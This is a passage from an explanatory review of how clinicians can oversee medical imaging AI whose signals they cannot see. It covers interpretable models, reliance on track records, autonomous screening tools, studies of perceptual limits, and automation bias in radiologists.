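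The patient's history also helps a doctor decide how to act on a flag. In a group where 1% of people will develop pancreatic cancer within three years, a flag from REDMOD raises the probability to about 4%. If weight loss and new diabetes had already raised one patient's risk to 3%, the flag would raise it to about 11%, assuming the symptoms and the flag are independent evidence. A doctor might well order an MRI at 11% but not at 4%.

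This gives the clinician real work to do, checking whether the software had a usable image and judging how worried to be about the patient. It is not verification, because the clinician still does not know whether this particular flag is correct.

### Use only models whose reasons a clinician can inspect

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would change the software instead of asking more of the clinician. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is the best-known case for interpretable models, meaning models whose reasoning a person can follow from input to output. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues roughly as follows:

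1. When a wrong decision could seriously harm someone, a person should be able to check the reasoning behind it.
2. An explanation that developers add to a black box afterwards does not allow this, because it is only a second, simpler model of the first. If it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If it doesn't always match, it is sometimes false.
3. Where many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to follow.
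4. So developers should use interpretable models for such decisions, and should not use a black box where an interpretable model performs as well.

The best support for the third premise comes from tabular data. In one of Rudin's examples, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that some US courts use.

Images are harder, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin and her colleagues have therefore built networks that classify images by comparison, including one for breast lumps in 2021. During training, the network stores small patches from scans with known answers, such as the spiky edge of a cancerous lump. It then compares each part of a new mammogram with the stored patches, scores how closely they match, and combines the scores into an answer. A radiologist can check each pair of patches and reject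 a comparison that makes no sense.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares this approach with explaining black boxes afterwards and with relying on a tool's record, and also favours interpretable models. Grote's reasons are practical. Opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model will work on new patients, and harder for clinicians to combine its output with their own judgement.

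A person can follow reasoning without being able to tell whether it is right. Half of REDMOD's classifier is a weighted sum of 40 measurements, which anyone could follow with a spreadsheet. But most of the measurements describe how brightness varies in filtered copies of the scan, and radiologists have no clinical experience of what a healthy value would be.

A comparison network would have the same problem. It could show that a patch of normal-looking tissue resembles a patch from a woman who later developed cancer, but the radiologist would still see two patches of normal-looking tissue. Being able to inspect a model therefore doesn't guarantee that a clinician can check its output. It isn't necessary either. When a deep network circles a lung nodule, a radiologist can check the nodule in seconds, even though nobody can follow the network's reasoning.

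The interpretable model may also be less accurate. If it misses cancers that a black box would have found, the clinician understands the model better, but the patients who have those cancers are worse off.

Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues published a partial answer in 2024, a breast cancer risk model called AsymMirai. It keeps the early stages of Mirai but bases its score only on how much each area of one breast differs from the matching area of the other. Radiologists already compare the two breasts when they read a mammogram. AsymMirai was somewhat less accurate than Mirai, but close enough to suggest that a good part of Mirai's signal lies in these differences. However, AsymMirai compares the network's internal measurements of the two breasts, so a radiologist may see nothing unusual in the area it marks.

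Inspecting a model can be useful even when clinicians cannot see the signal it is meant to detect. If a network's stored patches showed a scanner's label instead of breast tissue, a radiologist would know at once that it had learned a shortcut, even without understanding the real signal. Helping people find such faults is probably the best reason to prefer interpretable models for imperceptible signals, though inspection usually won't reveal whether the output for a particular patient is correct.

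### Test the tool and rely on its record

Other researchers think the demand for reasons is a mistake. Many start from an idea of the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for judging its result. He called it essentially opaque if the limits of human minds mean the person could never know them all.

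An image model with millions of weights seems opaque in the stronger sense. Its developer can look up any single weight, but even if the code were published, nobody could take in all the weights together and work out why they produce a score of 0.7 for one patient and 0.2 for another.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2021 that people can be justified in trusting an opaque process. They call their position computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people are justified in trusting their eyesight even if they don't know how the retina works.

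Durán and Jongsma look for four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable. Developers should test that the program does the intended calculation and that its results match reality. They should also test whether the results hold up when conditions vary. The algorithm, or others like it, should have a history of success, and experts in the field should judge that the results make sense. Engineers call the first kind "verification and validation", where "verification" means checking the program, not one patient's output. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a reliable output does not settle what a doctor should do, which raises separate ethical questions.

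The philosopher Alex London gave the medical version of the argument in 2019:

1. Doctors often do not know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood.
2. Plausible explanations have led doctors badly astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false.
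3. Careful testing can establish that something works without establishing why.
4. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain will harm patients whom the better model would have helped.
5. So regulators and hospitals should require evidence of accuracy, and should not insist on explanations.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He adds that clinicians' own judgement is often opaque, while a model's accuracy is at least easy to measure. An experienced doctor may not be able to explain exactly how they adjusted a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently.

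Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reassure a clinician that an individual output is right, and that thorough testing on varied groups of patients is a better safeguard. In the five-society statement, Brady and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, say that a tool nobody can explain may need stronger evidence than usual, including tests at several hospitals and in real-world use.

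A model that has performed well in tests can still make dangerous errors, though. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records had in fact died less often, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in serious danger. Further tests on similar records would only have confirmed that the model was accurate. The researchers knew about the problem because an interpretable model trained on the same data had shown the rule linking asthma to lower risk.

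London replies that a hospital should use a model only for the task on which people have tested it. The pneumonia model had a record of predicting deaths among patients who received the usual care, but not of deciding who should receive that care. This seems right, but it makes a good record much harder to obtain, because someone has to study what happens to patients when doctors act on the output, as well as measure accuracy on stored scans.

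### Does a drug's record transfer better than a model's?

London's argument depends heavily on the comparison with drugs. A doctor who prescribes lithium relies on trials conducted elsewhere. If a model's record does not carry over between hospitals as trial results do, the comparison supports the argument less than it appears to.

An image model's result depends on the scan, and scans vary between hospitals. An aspirin tablet, by contrast, contains the same molecule everywhere, although London acknowledges that people in clinics often do not resemble people in trials. Brady and colleagues warn that an AI tool's error rate may differ substantially from its test results when the hospital has a different make of scanner, different settings or a different mix of patients. A hospital can also change its scans unintentionally, for example by updating a scanner's software.

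The model can also change. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast screening product whose update changed the share of women it would recall so much that its threshold had to be reset.

The outside test of EchoNext-Mini, the heart model, suggests that some parts of a model's track record carry over to a new hospital better than others. The model's ranking of patients held up, but its calibration for individual conditions was poor.

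Drugs have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks. It will prevent 50 heart attacks per 1,000 patients in a group where 200 would have had one, but only 5 per 1,000 in a group where 20 would have. The proportional effect often carries over from one group to another, so a doctor who knows the patients' risk can work out how many will benefit. No similarly simple calculation predicts how a new scanner will shift a model's scores.

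Drugs also go through harder tests than radiology tools do. Regulators usually require randomised trials in patients, and London notes that half of the drugs that reach the final phase of testing fail there, despite promising earlier results. Very few cleared radiology tools have a registered trial. It would be surprising if all of them did as well in patients as on stored scans.

A new model is easier to test than a new drug in one respect, because a hospital can run it on last year's scans. Brady and colleagues recommend a local test like this before a hospital starts using a tool, and a new evaluation at least once a year. They also suggest rerunning a fixed set of difficult cases to see whether the results have changed. Laboratories check their blood analysers similarly, using control samples, and a laboratory test is probably a better comparison for an image model than a drug is. Brady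 and colleagues admit, however, that a rigorous local test may not be feasible everywhere, and they cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their AI's accuracy.

Local testing is especially slow for imperceptible signals. The quick method is to compare the tool's outputs with radiologists' reports. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects both and lets hospitals compare their results with national figures. In 2026 it covered 12 uses, including bleeding in the skull, collapsed lungs and breast density, all of which radiologists can assess for themselves. Brady and colleagues say this method may not work for risk scores, because only patients' later health can show whether the scores were right. To test a five-year risk score on its own patients, a hospital needs scans that are at least five years old, and it may have replaced the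 scanner that made them since then.

On the whole, a drug's record probably transfers better than a model's. This conclusion comes from how drugs and models work, not from a study that compared them directly. It doesn't rule out relying on a model's record, but it means each hospital has to keep updating that record with data from its own patients.

### Let the tool act alone on bounded tasks

Supporters of autonomous AI would take the clinician out of some decisions altogether. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast screening software, defines an autonomous tool as one that reports a case in place of a radiologist and not alongside one. Their argument is:

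1. Some tasks are narrow and repetitive, and a tool can do them reliably. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, according to the company.
2. A human check of every output takes time that radiologists do not have, and people sometimes overrule a correct output or introduce errors of their own.
3. Continuous monitoring can show when a tool's performance changes, and can return the work to people.
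4. So the tool should do those tasks alone.

AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that even the two American societies that wrote to the FDA in 2020 recommended starting with software that looks for undiagnosed chronic conditions, such as emphysema, fatty liver and osteoporosis, in people scanned for another reason.

Regulators have authorised a small number of autonomous imaging tools. The first was IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 and which IntuitionLabs lists under its current name, LumineticsCore. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. The FDA has since cleared at least two other products for the same task, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Europe has gone further into radiology. The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported the 2022 clearance of Oxipit's ChestLink.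 Vara received a European certificate for its Autonomous Triage mode in September 2026.

| Tool | Authorisation | What it does alone | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | US, 2018 | Reads retinal photographs in primary care | Eye specialists examine the patients it flags |
| ChestLink | EU, 2022 | Reports chest X-rays that it classes as normal | Radiologists read the others |
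| Autonomous Triage, from Vara | EU, 2026 | Reports screening mammograms that it classes as clearly normal | At least one radiologist reads each of the others |

Some products that appear similar are not autonomous. Healthcare Dive reports that the companies Aidoc and Cognita have received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which speeds up the agency's review, for software that reads chest X-rays and drafts reports. A radiologist still has to review each draft.

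The evidence behind the authorised tools varies. Researchers tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes in primary care clinics, where doctors would use it, and found a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 90%. Vara's main evidence is less direct, because the German study the company relies on tested AI as an aid to radiologists, not as a replacement for them (The Next Web, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

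That study, called PRAIM, included 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software's help and 5.7 without it. But the radiologists chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. The company also funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. Radiologists also still read the scans in the Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammography.

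The company relies on its monitoring system, ATMON, to deal with the remaining risk. The system tracks each site's threshold, X-ray equipment, daily results, cancer detection rate, and recall rate. If these move outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara compares this to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots.

Monitoring of this kind can catch some faults quickly. If a new X-ray machine led the software to clear 80% of mammograms instead of 60%, the daily figures would show it. A modest rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. Suppose the software clears 12,000 women a year at one site, and 12 of them would normally turn out to have cancer before their next screening. If that number rose to 18, the site could not confidently distinguish the change from chance, and it could count the cancers only after they appeared. Brady and colleagues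 point out that autonomous AI tools in general can go on giving wrong results until enough data have accumulated to reveal them.

Supporters can fairly answer that radiologists miss cancers too, and that a small decline in one radiologist's performance would be just as hard to detect. The AI should be compared with current practice rather than perfection. The company does not expect screening programmes to adopt the mode immediately, and hopes the certificate will make larger prospective studies possible. Those studies would need to test the mode in which no radiologist looks at the images.

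The existing autonomous tools provide little evidence about imperceptible signals because they all do work that people can do. An eye specialist can review a sample of the retinal photographs, and a radiologist can reread a sample of the cleared mammograms, to check whether the software is still right. Nobody could audit REDMOD that way. The argument for removing the clinician, that a human check only adds delay, is strongest for tools like REDMOD because a second look at the scan reveals so little. But it is also hardest to find out whether those tools are working.

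### Five questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many needless biopsies are worth one early diagnosis. Much of it, though, depends on five questions that evidence could answer:

1. **Are the signals beyond human sight, or has nobody learned to see them?** If readers can learn to recognise a signal, they can check outputs by looking again, and interpretable models might help to teach them.
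2. **Can clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones?** The case for checking every output assumes that they can, and that they reject more wrong outputs than correct ones.
3. **Do explanations let clinicians check what they cannot see?** Rudin doubts this for explanations of black boxes but hopes for more from interpretable models. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would rely on testing instead.
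4. **Can a second test confirm what no reader can see?** If an MRI or a biopsy can settle the matter in time, a clinician can verify a flag without finding anything in the original scan.
5. **Can testing the tool as a whole reveal hidden errors?** London's position depends on this, and so does the case for autonomous tools, which would have no clinician to catch the errors that testing missed.

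## Are the signals beyond human sight, or has nobody learned to see them?

Trained readers may miss a signal because the human eye cannot register it, or because nobody has worked out what to look for. Teaching could enable readers to check for the signal by eye, but only in the second case.

### What the eye cannot register

In 2007 Tom Kimpe and Tom Tuytschaever estimated that people can distinguish between 720 and 900 shades of grey on a medical display, far fewer than the 4,000 or so in a CT scan. Many ordinary screens show only 256. Radiologists routinely work around these limits by windowing, or stretching a narrow range of the stored values over the whole range from black to white. CT scanners record brightness in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. A typical window for the abdomen covers 400 units, so each shade on a 256-shade screen represents one or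 two units, while a window of 200 units would give every unit its own shade.

Noise is a more serious limit. Suppose early disease made one half of the pancreas one unit darker than the other, on a scan where noise randomly shifts each pixel by about 10 units. No single pixel would reveal the difference, but a program can average all the pixels in each half. If the noise in each pixel were independent, averaging 10,000 pixels would reduce the noise from 10 units to 0.1, and the difference would stand out. In real scans, the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, so averaging still helps, but less.

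The visibility of a pattern also depends on its size. People detect faint stripes most easily when about three to five pairs of light and dark stripes fit into one degree of their view, which is about a centimetre on a screen a little over half a metre away. Much finer or broader patterns need stronger contrast to be visible. Zooming changes the size of a pattern, but a reader needs a reason to zoom in on that spot.

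Averaging a weak texture over a whole organ is probably the hardest of these tasks for a person. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees of the visual field, so a reader has to examine an organ piece by piece, and a pancreas can appear in dozens of CT slices. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) notes that software, by contrast, typically processes a whole image at the same resolution.

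Better displays could overcome some of these limits. Most of the measurements in REDMOD, the pancreas model, come from filtered copies of the scan, and a program could show a radiologist those copies or colour the pancreas by texture. But the radiologist would then be looking at the software's measurement, so agreeing with it would not be an independent check.

### Fine detail that radiologists ignored

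None of this shows that models rely on detail that people miss. Makino and colleagues tested whether they do by blurring mammograms step by step. If a blur changes an answer, the answer must have depended on the detail that the blur removed. The mildest blur mainly affected patterns that repeat every 0.17 millimetres or less on the breast, and the strongest affected patterns of up to about 4 millimetres.

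Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams once and said whether each breast contained cancer. For each reading, the researchers randomly picked one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Five neural networks, which the team had trained on unblurred mammograms, judged every exam at every level. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of the blur from the difficulty of each case and the habits of each reader. They compared each group only with its own results on unblurred images, because radiologists and networks work under different conditions.

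For soft tissue lesions, such as masses and areas of distorted tissue, blurring the images had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating cancers from other cases. The networks had evidently relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not use.

In 120 of the exams, seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions on each image, and the researchers blurred either the inside or the outside of those regions. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside lowered the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring the inside lowered it less. So the networks relied partly on detail in tissue that the radiologists had not found especially suspicious.

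This is weaker evidence for a signal beyond human sight than it first appears. According to earlier work the team cites, radiologists can see blur from about 0.4 millimetres, and people and networks still differed when the blur was stronger than that. The radiologists could therefore see at least some of the detail but did not use it. Ignoring it may not have made them less accurate, because new networks trained on blurred mammograms separated soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as the original networks had, so coarser features must have been enough. The sample was also small, with only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

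The result for microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, was inconclusive. Blurring hides the specks, so both the radiologists and the networks did worse. Both groups may have been using the specks, or they may have been using different but equally fine details. The method can reveal a difference only when blurring affects one group and not the other. If the researchers had pooled the two kinds of lesion, they would have concluded that radiologists and networks responded to blur in much the same way.

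### Half a second with a mammogram

Some radiologists say that a mammogram can look bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this feeling in four experiments with 49 breast radiologists, reported in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. Each image appeared for half a second, too briefly for a proper search. The radiologists then rated how abnormal it had looked. In most of the experiments, they first clicked on the most likely location of an abnormality. The abnormal cases had subtle masses or distortions, because spotting a bright white dot in half a second would not be surprising.

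The researchers measured performance with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The measure is based on a model in which each glimpse produces some level of suspicion, and these levels form one bell curve for normal mammograms and another, equally wide, for abnormal ones. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At 0, the curves coincide and the radiologist is guessing. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a radiologist at that level who flagged every mammogram with a suspicion level above the midpoint between the centres would flag 69% of abnormal mammograms and 31% of normal ones.

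The radiologists reached a d′ of about 1, but they could not say where the abnormality was. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed in the right region, compared with 18% expected from random clicking.

This suggests they were responding to something spread across the breast. They could do the task with an image of one breast, so they did not need to compare the two sides. They did better than chance (a d′ of about 0.6) even when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other. Their ratings did not vary with breast density. They did much better on images containing only fine detail (0.79) than on those containing only coarse detail (0.26).

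The last experiment used small patches, each showing about an eighth of a breast. For patches without a lesion from women with cancer, d′ was only 0.33 to 0.40. If eight such patches gave independent evidence, combining them would multiply d′ by the square root of eight, to about 1, which is roughly what radiologists achieved with a whole breast. So experts seem able to average a weak texture signal, at least across one flat image.

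Perhaps radiologists register fine texture at a glance but do not use it when they read a mammogram normally. That would reconcile these results with the blurring study, in which removing fine detail did not change how radiologists judged soft tissue lesions. But this is only a guess, because the two teams defined fine detail differently and tested different readers.

### Three years before a visible cancer

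The opposite-breast result raised the possibility that the signal appears before a tumour does. *Detecting the "gist" of breast cancer in mammograms* (Evans, Culpan and Wolfe, 2019) tested 59 expert observers on mammograms taken three years before a cancer became visible, mixed with mammograms of women who stayed healthy. Most of the observers were radiologists, and 11 were British radiographers, who are trained to read mammograms but are not doctors.

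In the first three experiments, with 41 of the observers, d′ was 0.21 or 0.22. This was reliably above chance, but the AUC was only about 0.54.

The fourth experiment was closer to ordinary practice because the researchers mixed in mammograms with visible cancers. The 18 radiologists averaged a d′ of 0.13 on the earlier scans, which was indistinguishable from guessing. But six of them who worked only on breast imaging and read 6,000 to 8,000 mammograms a year had a d′ of 1, nearly as high as on the visible cancers.

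There are good reasons to doubt that these six readers have such a skill. The researchers singled them out after the experiment, and say it should be repeated with readers chosen in advance. The group's average also implies that the other 12 had a mean d′ of around −0.3, which would mean they found the future cancers *less* suspicious than the healthy scans. Such a wide spread in both directions looks at least partly like chance.

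In an earlier experiment, a group that included Evans and Wolfe did find a small effect when it mixed the two kinds of scan. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested 23 readers from Australia and New Zealand on scans that were taken two years before diagnosis and showed no visible sign of cancer. The median AUC was 0.555, and individual readers ranged from 0.45 to 0.67.

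Practice may improve the skill. In the first three of the 2019 experiments, observers who had read more mammograms in the past year did better, while years of experience made no difference. But this may be because people with a talent for the work read more mammograms. In earlier tests, people with no training in reading mammograms performed at chance.

A radiologist's vague feeling that something is wrong can be informative, even when the radiologist cannot locate a cancer. Brennan and colleagues cite evidence from screening that women recalled because of such a feeling were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely as other women to develop large, aggressive cancers within 3 to 10 years.

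But the feeling is far too weak to verify an AI's output. Suppose 8% of a tool's flags are correct. If a radiologist with a d′ of 0.2 glanced at a flagged scan, the probability that the flag was correct would rise to only about 9% if the scan seemed suspicious and fall to about 7% if it seemed fine. These figures assume that the radiologist and the software respond to different things, and the glance would add less if both respond to the same texture.

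Readers might do better with more time. Evans and colleagues suggest telling them that half of the women will develop cancer and letting them look for as long as they like.

### Teaching people to tell sex from a retina

Nobody told the radiologists in the half-second experiments what to look for, because nobody knew. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how a model like Google's can tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and to teach people to do the same.

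The researchers trained their own network on about 3,300 photographs. They then studied saliency maps and pictures that a program had altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions had more prominent blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From these impressions the researchers wrote down 14 specific guesses. They tested each one by taking measurements in 100 new photographs, and nine held up. When they retested those nine in another 400 photographs, five held up.

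In male eyes, the vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points. They also covered more of the upper retina on the temple side, and the area around the optic disc was darker. All five differences were small. For example, male eyes averaged 349 branching points and female eyes 333, but the standard deviation within each sex was about 55.

The team then showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked them to choose the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, they were right 65.9% of the time. A group of 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. The ophthalmologists' experience had not taught them to see the difference, and it did not help them learn.

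An AUC is also the probability of ranking a pair correctly, so the two kinds of score are roughly comparable. The team's own network had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. People had learned most of what they could from this network, but their scores remained far below Google's AUC of 0.97. Ipek Oruç, who led the work, concludes in VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that there are more differences to discover.

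Some of the signals may be in the fovea, the small pit that gives sharp central vision. In an external test, the network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* predicted sex correctly for 85% of healthy eyes, but for only 69% of eyes with a diseased fovea. None of the five signs that Delavari and colleagues confirmed involves the fovea.

The experiment shows that people can learn part of a signal that experts had overlooked, but not that they could use it to check an AI. Clinicians see one patient at a time, and a score of 66% on pairs corresponds to only about 61% on single photographs, if viewers' levels of suspicion for the two kinds of photograph follow bell curves of equal width. The team tested people straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how long the skill lasts.

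### A cancer risk signal with a location

Breast cancer risk would be more useful to teach, and AsymMirai, the simplified version of Mirai, is a place to start. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) first ran Mirai on mammograms they had altered with mirror images to make the two breasts identical. Mirai consistently rated these as low risk, even when the breast contained a lesion that needed attention, so it must depend heavily on differences between the left and right sides.

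AsymMirai bases its score only on the difference between the two breasts at the place where they differ most, and it draws a box around that place. Its AUC for five-year risk was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for Mirai on the same mammograms. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores.

A teacher can point to a box, which covers only a twenty-fifth of the image. Sometimes a reader can see at once why the score is misleading. In one false alarm, staff had positioned the breast badly. In another, an implant was missing from one image but visible on the other side.

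The position of the box may also be informative. Among 183 women whose box barely moved between screenings, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because about five of all 549 women with a stable box and a repeat screening developed cancer. This rate was lower than in the full dataset, so a difference that stays in one place is not alarming in itself.

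Later projects have used the same idea to build better software. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) describes a model that tracks the most asymmetric spot from one screening to the next and gives it more weight if it stays in the same place. The model in *Mammo-FM* (2025) makes a similar left-right comparison and is trained partly to match Mirai's scores.

Donnelly and colleagues report no experiment on whether radiologists can learn to see these differences. The differences lie in the network's internal measurements, so they may not be visible at all. Asymmetry is probably not the main thing that radiologists sense in half a second, since they can do that task from an image of just one breast.

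Other training experiments have taught signs that experts already knew. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who practised with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *Student Performance in Bitewing Caries Detection*, 52 dental students learned to find tooth decay on X-rays, and their sensitivity rose from 68% to 75%. AI can evidently help with teaching, but in both cases a human expert could have marked the right answers.

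### What a training study would have to test

The four senses of "invisible" were a finding the reader overlooked, a sign nobody has learned to recognize, a signal spread over the whole image, and a signal too faint to see. Most of these cases fit more than one sense.

| Signal | Most likely sense | Can people learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail in mammograms with soft tissue lesions | Unlearned and spread out | Perhaps, but it may not improve their accuracy |
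| Half-second impression of cancer | Spread out | Partly, probably through practice |
| Sex in retinal photographs | Unlearned for five signs, unknown for the rest | Yes, for part of the signal |
| Left-right differences in AsymMirai | Unlearned or too faint | Unknown |
| Pancreas scans that REDMOD flags | Overlooked in some patients, spread out or too faint in others | Unknown |

Mammograms would be the best scans for testing whether radiologists can learn to see these signals, because screening programmes hold many old ones with known outcomes. Researchers would select scans that radiologists had passed as normal, including some from women who later developed cancer. They would randomly assign radiologists to one of two courses of equal length. One group would study the areas that a model such as AsymMirai marks, and practise on scans with feedback about who developed cancer. The other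 would practise on ordinary cases. Both groups would then read new scans from a different hospital, without AI or a time limit, immediately after the course and again some months later.

The study should also include enlarged, filtered and high-contrast versions of the scans. If trained readers succeeded with the original images, they had only needed to learn the signal, but if they succeeded only with the altered versions, the signal was too faint to see on an ordinary display.

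The most important test for oversight would use only scans that the AI had flagged and ask readers to tell the correct flags from the false alarms. Readers who had learned to imitate the model would agree with both, so their agreement would verify nothing. To tell them apart, readers would need to learn something that the model's score leaves out.

Such a study would need dozens of readers and several hundred scans. With 100 future cancers and 100 healthy controls, the standard error of a single reader's AUC is about 0.04, so an improvement from 0.55 to 0.60 could easily be chance. A clear success would show that people can learn the signal. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the course might have taught the wrong features. The ophthalmologists had also looked at retinas for years without noticing signs that they later learned in 15 minutes.

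## Can clinicians tell right AI outputs from wrong ones?

When clinicians cannot see the signal behind an AI's output, they have to accept or reject the output on other grounds. Their review helps patients only if they are more likely to reject wrong outputs than right ones, and for an accurate tool the difference has to be large.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is right with probability p. A reviewer who cannot see the signal reverses a share q of its answers at random. The final answer is right if the tool was right and the reviewer left it alone, which has probability p(1 − q). It is also right if the tool was wrong and the reviewer happened to reverse it, which has probability (1 − p)q. Adding the two gives:

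accuracy = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p − q(2p − 1)

Random overrides make the results worse if the tool is right more than half the time. For example, if the tool is right 90% of the time and the reviewer reverses 20% of its answers at random, accuracy falls to 74%. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer reverses 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

Real reviewers know something about the patient, so their choices are not random. Suppose the tool is right a share p of the time, and reviewers reverse a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Accuracy is then p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h, which is higher than the tool's alone only if h/f is greater than p/(1 − p). To improve on a tool that is right 90% of the time, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. For a tool that is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely.

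A patient's history is sometimes that informative. For example, a radiologist may know that a suspicious area is a scar from an old operation that the software has no record of. Relying on a weaker clue can do harm, as these invented figures for a tool with 90% accuracy show.

| What the reviewer goes by | Wrong answers reversed | Right answers reversed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 90% |
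| Chance | 20% | 20% | 74% |
| A weak clue from the history | 60% | 20% | 78% |
| A strong clue from the history | 45% | 3% | 92% |

The weak clue is three times as common with wrong answers as with right ones, but a reviewer who acts on it creates more errors than they correct. Gaube and colleagues call the goal appropriate reliance, which means intervening when an output is wrong and trusting the tool when it works well.

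Accuracy is a poor measure for screening because it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Most screening flags are wrong, so a reviewer who rejected all of them would have high accuracy but find no disease. A more useful measure is whether the share of correct flags rises after review. If a tool flags 108 people, nine of whom have the disease, a reviewer who rejects half the flags at random leaves 54, of which four or five are correct. The share is still 8%, but half as many patients are found. A reviewer who can tell correct flags from wrong ones would raise that share.

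### When the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on how radiologists respond to wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

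| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group did much better than the others but still got most of the mammograms wrong. That group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

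These falls probably overstate the harm. Correct suggestions may have raised the 82% above what the radiologists would have scored alone, and the two columns come from different mammograms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a tool in use. But these radiologists often followed wrong suggestions even though they could see the evidence. A clinician looking at a scan that appears normal has even less reason to reject the AI's finding.

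Experience seems to help most when the AI raises a false alarm about something visible. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times, presumably because they had seen enough harmless variations to recognise one. Readers can't have that kind of experience with a signal they have never learned to see.

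A more recent experiment used a real product, made by the company Lunit. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with it six weeks later. The software marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 mammograms from healthy women that it flagged.

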